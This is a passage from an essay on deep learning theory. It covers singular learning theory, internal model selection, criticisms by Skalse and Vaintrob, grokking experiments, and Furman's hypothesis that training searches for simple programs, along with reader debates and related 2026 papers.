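|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 395.4 | A |
| 8,000 | 844.9 | 849.4 | A |
| 8,200 | 865.1 | 860.6 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 5,575.6 | B |

The odds favour the simpler subclass, A, until about 8,100 samples, and the more accurate one, B, after that. The change is abrupt because the odds equal e raised to the difference in the subclasses' free energies. They are about 83 to 1 in favour of A at 8,000 samples and about 87 to 1 in favour of B at 8,200. Hoogland calls this process internal model selection.

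Internal model selection could explain why the same network generalizes from true labels and memorizes random ones. A simple subclass may already fit the true labels well, but no simple subclass fits random labels well, so the learner has to move to a complex one.

This explanation assumes that some low-loss solutions also have low λ. Hoogland concedes that the theory does not explain why they should, and returns to the post's questions about what kinds of data are natural and what is special about network architectures. The post's account of compositional targets suggests part of an answer. If a network has a million weights but its target needs only 10,000 of them, and the rest can belong to dead neurons, then λ is at most 5,000. By Watanabe's formula, a million samples would bring the Bayes generalization error down to 0.005 or less, even though the network has as many weights as samples.

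### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Earlier in November 2023, Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, had argued that the theory does not explain generalization at all. Joar Skalse's main example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Several of these polynomials pass through the single data point (1, 1), including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more parameters can vary around it, so the theory would favour a complicated solution over a simple one.

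Skalse is right that a low λ need not mean a simple function, but the example does not show this as it stands. A product of parameters adds ½ to λ whether or not the product is zero, so with inputs spread over an interval, every polynomial in the class has λ = 5/2. A smaller term in the full free energy formula slightly favours coefficients of zero. Writing the coefficient of x⁴ as 1 + θ³ repairs the example. Changes in θ near zero then barely affect the coefficient, so λ is lower when the coefficient is 1 than when it is 0.

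Murfet accepted this in the comments. He explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights, which depends on the model and is not the same as the length of the shortest program for a function. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

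The two sides still disagree about where to look for the rest of the explanation. One defender called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere, and suggested that the geometry of the loss might contain all the relevant information. Skalse says that inferring generalization from this geometry requires assumptions about the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Skalse thinks this map is the explanation, because random weights are exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complex one, and training resembles picking at random among the weights that fit the data.

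Skalse's account also has a gap. Another commenter showed that any parameter-function map with a short description gives very complex functions a low probability, and this is true even of maps for polynomials that generalize badly. Networks must therefore differ by giving high probability to the simple functions that matter in practice, so Skalse's account also depends on how well the architecture suits real-world targets.

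### How much data does the theory need?

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the amount of data grows without limit. Skalse objected that generalization is no mystery in that limit, since classical theory already guarantees it for any model class of finite capacity. Murfet replied that only experiments can settle whether the formula works with realistic amounts of data, and that it had worked surprisingly well in small models.

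Dmitry Vaintrob gives a case where singular learning theory (SLT) does not explain generalization. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a network with one input, 128 tanh units and no bias terms learns the function that is always zero. It has 256 weights, and setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero is enough to produce this function, so the theory gives λ = 64. But Vaintrob shows that an estimate of λ would reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset. At realistic dataset sizes n, the estimate is much lower, and in his experiment it grew roughly with the square of log n.

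Many combinations of weights affect the output too little to detect from the data. Suppose changing a weight w raises the loss by w²/1,000,000, with w between −1 and 1. A thousand samples are too few to distinguish one value of w from another, so the weight is free in practice, but a billion are enough, and the weight then counts as an ordinary one. The true λ includes this weight regardless of the number of samples. In Vaintrob's example, the generalization error at realistic sizes is therefore smaller than the theory's prediction of λ/n.

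In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob raises another problem, which more data would make worse. Almost any small imperfection removes a nontrivial singularity. For example, if a network learns to write a matrix as a product of two others, the theory predicts a lower λ when some of the matrix's singular values (how strongly it stretches space in different directions) are exactly zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, many singular values are small but not zero, and Vaintrob finds that treating these as zero does not give even an approximately correct free energy.

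Vaintrob expects solutions that generalize well to occupy larger regions of low loss, but disputes that singularities determine the size of those regions in realistic networks. Vaintrob does not reject the free energy or the experiments that estimate λ. The objection therefore leaves the post's idea of a thermodynamics of learning intact, but removes much of the support for using Watanabe's formula to quantify it.

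### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A Bayesian learner weighs all settings of the parameters at once, whereas gradient descent starts from one setting and moves downhill in small steps. Skalse considers this difference a minor problem because experiments have found the two methods quite similar, while Murfet thought the gap was larger. Hoogland says in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that much of the field's work is checking which Bayesian predictions carry over to training by gradient descent.

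In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), his essay on learning as a search for simple programs, Furman gives an example where results about Bayesian learning cannot carry over to gradient descent. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. A large network can compute such a function with the key stored in its weights. With a 128-bit key there are 2^128 possible functions, and each yes/no example rules out about half of those that remain. A Bayesian learner would therefore need only about 130 examples, but an enormous amount of computation. Gradient descent runs in polynomial time, so if it could find the function, it would break the cryptography. Danhofer and colleagues make a similar argument about compositional functions.

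So the solution with the lowest free energy may be one that training never reaches. This matters less if real-world targets are nothing like ciphers, and Furman thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account is about 80% of the explanation. He also describes how free directions could affect gradient descent itself: the slope of the loss is zero along them and small nearby, so training tends to get stuck around singular solutions. Gradient descent would then tend to find the same kind of solution as Bayesian learning, but for a different reason.

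### Tests and a bound for finite data

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the theory on small models. One was a linear network with 100 inputs, a hidden layer of r units and 100 outputs. The theory predicts λ = r(200 − r)/2, and a curve fitted to the estimates had the same shape. At r = 100, the prediction is 5,000 and the fitted curve gives about 4,440.

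Polynomials with one ordinary parameter per coefficient gave estimates below the expected value of half the degree. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities that appear when the inputs lie in a short interval, but the model has no singularities, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. Vaintrob's explanation fits better. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, their hundredth power is always below 10^−30, so no realistic dataset is enough to determine the coefficient of that term.

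Lakkapragada also studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later generalizes, and tested the hypothesis that the time this takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the relationship was weak but in the expected direction. A second test, on another kind of small network, was inconclusive. In a separate trial on sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ than a model of a different type that generalized. This suggests that λ is a poor guide to generalization when comparing architectures, which agrees with Murfet's point that λ depends on the model.

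Even an accurate λ would predict errors only on new data from the same source as the training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so generalize differently.

Lucius Bushnaq derived a bound that avoids both this restriction and the need for unlimited data, in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). (AIT is algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs.) Take any setting of the weights that predicts well. Let V be the share of all settings whose predictions stay within a tolerance ε of it on every possible input. Over n predictions, a Bayesian learner's total error, in bits, is at most

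the total error of the good setting + nε + log₂(1/V)

If V is 2^−1,000, the last term is 1,000 bits however many predictions the learner makes, or 0.01 bits per prediction over 100,000 predictions. But V can be much smaller than the share that defines λ, because the settings must agree on every input the learner might meet, not just on average over the training source. The bound still assumes a Bayesian learner.

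Bushnaq's result resembles a known bound for Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method that considers all computer programs and favours short ones. Short programs have an advantage because any padding can follow them without changing what they compute. Dead neurons similarly let many settings of the weights give the same function. Bushnaq asks whether networks favour short programs almost as strongly as Solomonoff induction does. He doubts that every architecture does, since polynomials also satisfy his definition of a network. He tried and failed to prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning. One obstacle was that a neuron stays dead only while its constant is negative enough, so its weights can't vary as freely as the padding after a program.

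## How was the post received, and where was its argument taken?

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* drew little discussion. Its comment thread contains one objection and the question about no free lunch. Five later pages on LessWrong link to it. Two are essays that extend its argument: Hoogland's follow-up, which has 65 points from readers' votes, and Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* of 20 January 2026, which has 150. The other three are comments. One, from June 2023, is under a post about power-seeking in trained agents and has one point. Another, from December 2023, is probably only a notice to readers of the follow-up that the objection now also appears under the original post. The third, from November 2024, has 59 points and is on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform, a page for brief notes.

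Hoogland and Furman also promised a post on optimization, but it is not among these links, and the series seems to have stopped after generalization.

### Do networks generalize less than people think?

A reader objected that networks generalize much less than people think, so part of the puzzle is an illusion. The reader's main evidence was *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper on how transformers, the networks behind language models, fail on tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers.

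Another commenter replied that Hoogland uses "generalization" in the narrow sense of learning theory, to mean performance on new data from the same source as the training data. The commenter argued that if transformers can't solve recursive problems at all, that is a failure of approximation. The reader accepted this. Hoogland and Furman had already cited one of the reader's other sources, on the kinds of formal language that networks can handle, as evidence of what transformers cannot compute.

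The reply is right about the definition but a little hasty in its diagnosis. Suppose a network learns to multiply three-digit numbers but fails on five-digit ones. This would be a failure of approximation if no setting of its weights could multiply the longer numbers correctly. But such weights may exist, and training on three-digit examples may not have found them. The series has no theory of this second case, because the five-digit problems come from a different distribution than the training examples.

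The 2023 evidence no longer describes current models. Furman lists writing code and solving competition mathematics problems among the abilities that surprised experts, and both require long chains of dependent steps. Models that write out their intermediate results can also carry out more steps in sequence than they have layers. The general warning about unfamiliar data still applies, but it doesn't conflict with the post.

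### From small networks to simple programs

Furman's essay links to the post and repeats its argument about approximation, including the comparison with P and NC. Since Furman co-wrote the post, the essay continues its argument rather than independently supporting it. The example is now a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with about a million inputs, but the conclusion is still that networks would be hopeless if real-world functions were arbitrary. The essay drops smoothness from the explanation and relies only on composition, which Furman also uses to explain generalization and training.

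The hypothesis is that training searches for simple programs that explain the data. Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of such a search. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution made of small pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The claim is about what training puts into the weights, not the trivial sense in which every network is a program because it runs on a computer. Furman compares a network to a programmable chip, a generic grid of components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit.

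Boolean circuits connect this idea to the post. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two or three bits into one. Suppose the task is to decide whether an odd number of pixels in a black-and-white MNIST image are white. A lookup table needs 2^784 rows. A circuit can take the pixels one at a time and keep track of whether the count so far is odd, which takes 783 gates with a four-row table each, or 3,132 rows in all. For bits x and y, a network can compute each gate as

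x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

so the network is about as small as the circuit. In general, any function with a circuit of polynomial size has a network of polynomial size. Poggio's argument takes the same step, so Furman's also covers ciphers that no network could learn.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) has since given a more quantitative version of the argument. It describes how to compile explicit computations, including ones on real numbers, into networks with guaranteed limits on depth, width and size. This approach starts from an algorithm for the target, whereas the older theory starts from an assumption about the target's hidden structure.

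### What do trained networks contain?

Furman's best evidence comes from researchers who have looked inside trained networks. One example is the grokking of addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112. Furman credits this example to Power and colleagues, who reported grokking in 2022, but the details come from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs, but only much later got nearly all of the others right.

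By then the network has placed the numbers around circles, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. To score a candidate answer c for a + b, it sums cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies k. For 32 + 41, every term equals 1 at c = 73. At c = 74, a term with k = 1 would still be 0.998, but one with k = 40 would be −0.61, so several frequencies together pick out the right answer.

This is a program in Furman's sense, and it forms at about the time the network starts to generalize. But it is weaker than it looks as evidence that training itself prefers simple programs. Furman concedes in a footnote that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drives the change in this case, so the experimenters supplied some of the preference for simplicity themselves.

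The other main example is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, whose connections Olah and colleagues traced in 2020. A neuron that responds to dog heads takes its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the same edge detectors serve many categories. This example supports the post's central assumption better than any depth separation does, because the task is real and the network learned the steps by itself.

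Furman admits that such clean results are very rare. He argues that the mess inside most networks isn't evidence against hidden programs, and borrows a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study a chip running Atari games. They would never discover the game's subroutines by measuring and disabling single transistors, though the chip certainly runs a program. This is a fair warning about the tools, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since finding a readable circuit counts in its favour and failing to find one doesn't count against it.

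### Two gaps that Furman admits

The hypothesis doesn't define a program in a space of continuous weights. A program can't be just the function that the network computes, because a lookup table and the circle method give identical answers to every addition problem modulo 113. One also can't divide the space of weights into regions, one for each program. When program A has a subroutine that program B lacks, one can still move continuously through weight space from A to B, and Furman sees no natural point on the path where the subroutine disappears. He turns to singular learning theory because his main clue is the dead neuron, which lets a large network behave like a smaller one.

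The other gap is the lack of an explanation for how gradient descent finds simple programs. The usual loss function has no term for program length, and even the fastest known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time. Like Skalse, Furman suspects that the parameter-function map explains how gradient descent does it.

Furman starts from the fact that squared error is convex in the function the network computes. If that function could be moved in a straight line towards the target, the error would fall all the way. The same is true of polynomials, which learn far less well, so he reasons that the difference must come from the paths that the weights make available. He suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that simple programs may lie on the way to complex ones and that training may build up a solution in stages.

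*Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, a short note on LessWrong, instead counts the weight settings that produce each function, much as Skalse does. It proposes that random settings are more likely to produce functions that break down into simple pieces in many ways. That would explain a bias among random networks, but not why gradient descent is fast.

### Readers' objections

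One reader pointed out that the essay was wrong to call an ordinary Boolean circuit a universal model of computation, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. Furman agreed. The correct notion is a family of circuits, one for each input length, with a single procedure that generates them all. He also conceded that this procedure presupposes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The correction barely affects the argument about approximation, where the number of inputs is fixed anyway, but it undermines the essay's broader claim that composition alone yields all of computation.

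Another reader, Artemy, thought the essay was really about simple functions. He argued that all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so they are equally long as programs, and how well a network predicts depends only on its function. Furman replied that gradient descent never acts on the function apart from its implementation. Two networks can compute the same function but have different gradients, so training changes them differently. Furman agreed that a preference for simplicity helps only if real-world tasks have simple solutions, a fact about the world that the hypothesis doesn't explain. Artemy also observed that the choice of architecture affects generalization, which suggests that simplicity isn't the only bias.

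A reader raised parities, the most damaging example for a theory of search. The network has to compute whether an odd number of k relevant bits are 1, and training has to find those k bits among n. A small network can represent the answer, but training takes roughly n^k steps. With 784 bits, that is about 480 million steps for k = 3 and about 10^29 for k = 10. Ordinary linear algebra would find the relevant bits from about 800 error-free examples, so the obstacle is gradient descent.

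The same reader recalled an experiment in which the target combined k simple image problems in this way. Training on the final answer alone stopped working at around k = 4, but training with labels for the separate problems worked up to k = 20. Furman replied that what a network learns early can also affect what it can learn later.

The longest dispute was about the title. A reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory objected that "program synthesis" has for about 60 years meant practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, and that "program induction" would fit the essay better. Furman answered that "induction" suggests predicting sequences, and that training seems to construct a solution, whereas Solomonoff induction enumerates candidates. The reader pointed out that enumerating candidates is the first synthesis technique in a standard course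 on the subject. The reader was right on this point, and the title does invite misreading.

Furman then restated the thesis without the term, and the reader was surprised that anyone disagreed with it, asking what else a network would do besides find fairly simple solutions with shared parts. According to Furman, people at the leading AI companies would say much the same, while the average practitioner still thinks of networks as black boxes that fit curves. Both reactions make sense. It is easy to accept that networks reuse intermediate results, but the claim that training approximates Solomonoff induction is much stronger and can't be tested properly until someone has filled the two gaps.

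### Independent theory in 2026

Theorists with no evident connection to the post now make similar complaints about universal approximation. Zhao calls it a necessary sanity check, which shows that a good network exists but not that the network is small, that gradient descent can find it, or that it will predict well.

Hoogland and Furman conclude from this that the division into approximation, generalization and optimization is less suitable than it first seemed, because the same assumptions about targets help with more than one of them. Zhao instead considers the division a useful discipline, and warns that a theorem about training may concern networks so wide that they learn something quite unlike the compact solution that approximation theory describes. Parities support Zhao's view, since they are easy to represent but hard to learn.

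Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, come closest to the post's opening argument. They call it misleading to explain the success of networks by universal approximation, because even histograms have that property. But they don't consider restricting the set of targets enough.

About 288 quintillion functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set fit the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. One is the obvious guess, f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9. Restricting the targets to the 361 straight lines leaves only the first of these, while restricting them to the 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² leaves only the second. Choosing a small class therefore isn't enough without a reason to choose that one. Past experience alone can't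 provide the reason, because learning from earlier problems which class to choose is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore want a universal bias, which excludes no computable pattern but gives more weight to short programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, an old problem for Solomonoff induction. Their answer is to measure length relative to everything the learner can already access, such as software libraries and stored data. They prove that, up to a constant,

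the learner's extra loss compared with a rival ≤ the information about the data that the rival has and the learner lacks

A rival that favors the cubic from the start may do better, but only if its code already contains the equivalent of the observations. The theorem shows only that no realistic alternative would be much better, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. It also applies to an ideal that can't be computed, so it doesn't supply the proof that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing for single trained networks.

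The post's restriction has a different purpose, because Hoogland and Furman want to know which targets a network of reasonable size can represent, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues want to know which of many possible targets a learner should favour. A short program need not correspond to a small network. A few lines of code can factor a 300-digit number by trying every possible divisor, but this may take about 10^150 steps, too many for any network to carry out. A universal bias towards short programs therefore can't replace the post's assumption that real-world functions take few steps to compute.

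Ebtekar and colleagues cite work on actual networks that connects the two approaches. In that work, Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of weight space. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, so this is a step towards the bias that Furman needs. It is still an open question whether the result extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training.

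These parallels do not show that the post influenced anyone. In 1993, Barron was already asking how large a network must be, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite neither the post nor Furman's essay. The two groups do have slight connections. A commenter on the essay mentioned Ebtekar's work on defining simplicity, and both Furman and Ebtekar's group thank the researcher Cole Wyeth.

The post's closing prediction that the future of learning theory is physics also has a counterpart in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that such a theory is already emerging and proposes the name "learning mechanics" for it. The thermodynamics that Hoogland and Furman had in mind sorts functions and models into groups, whereas learning mechanics describes the training process. It is meant to predict the large-scale statistics of training precisely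 enough for experiments to prove it wrong. This makes it closer to the subject of the missing post on optimization.
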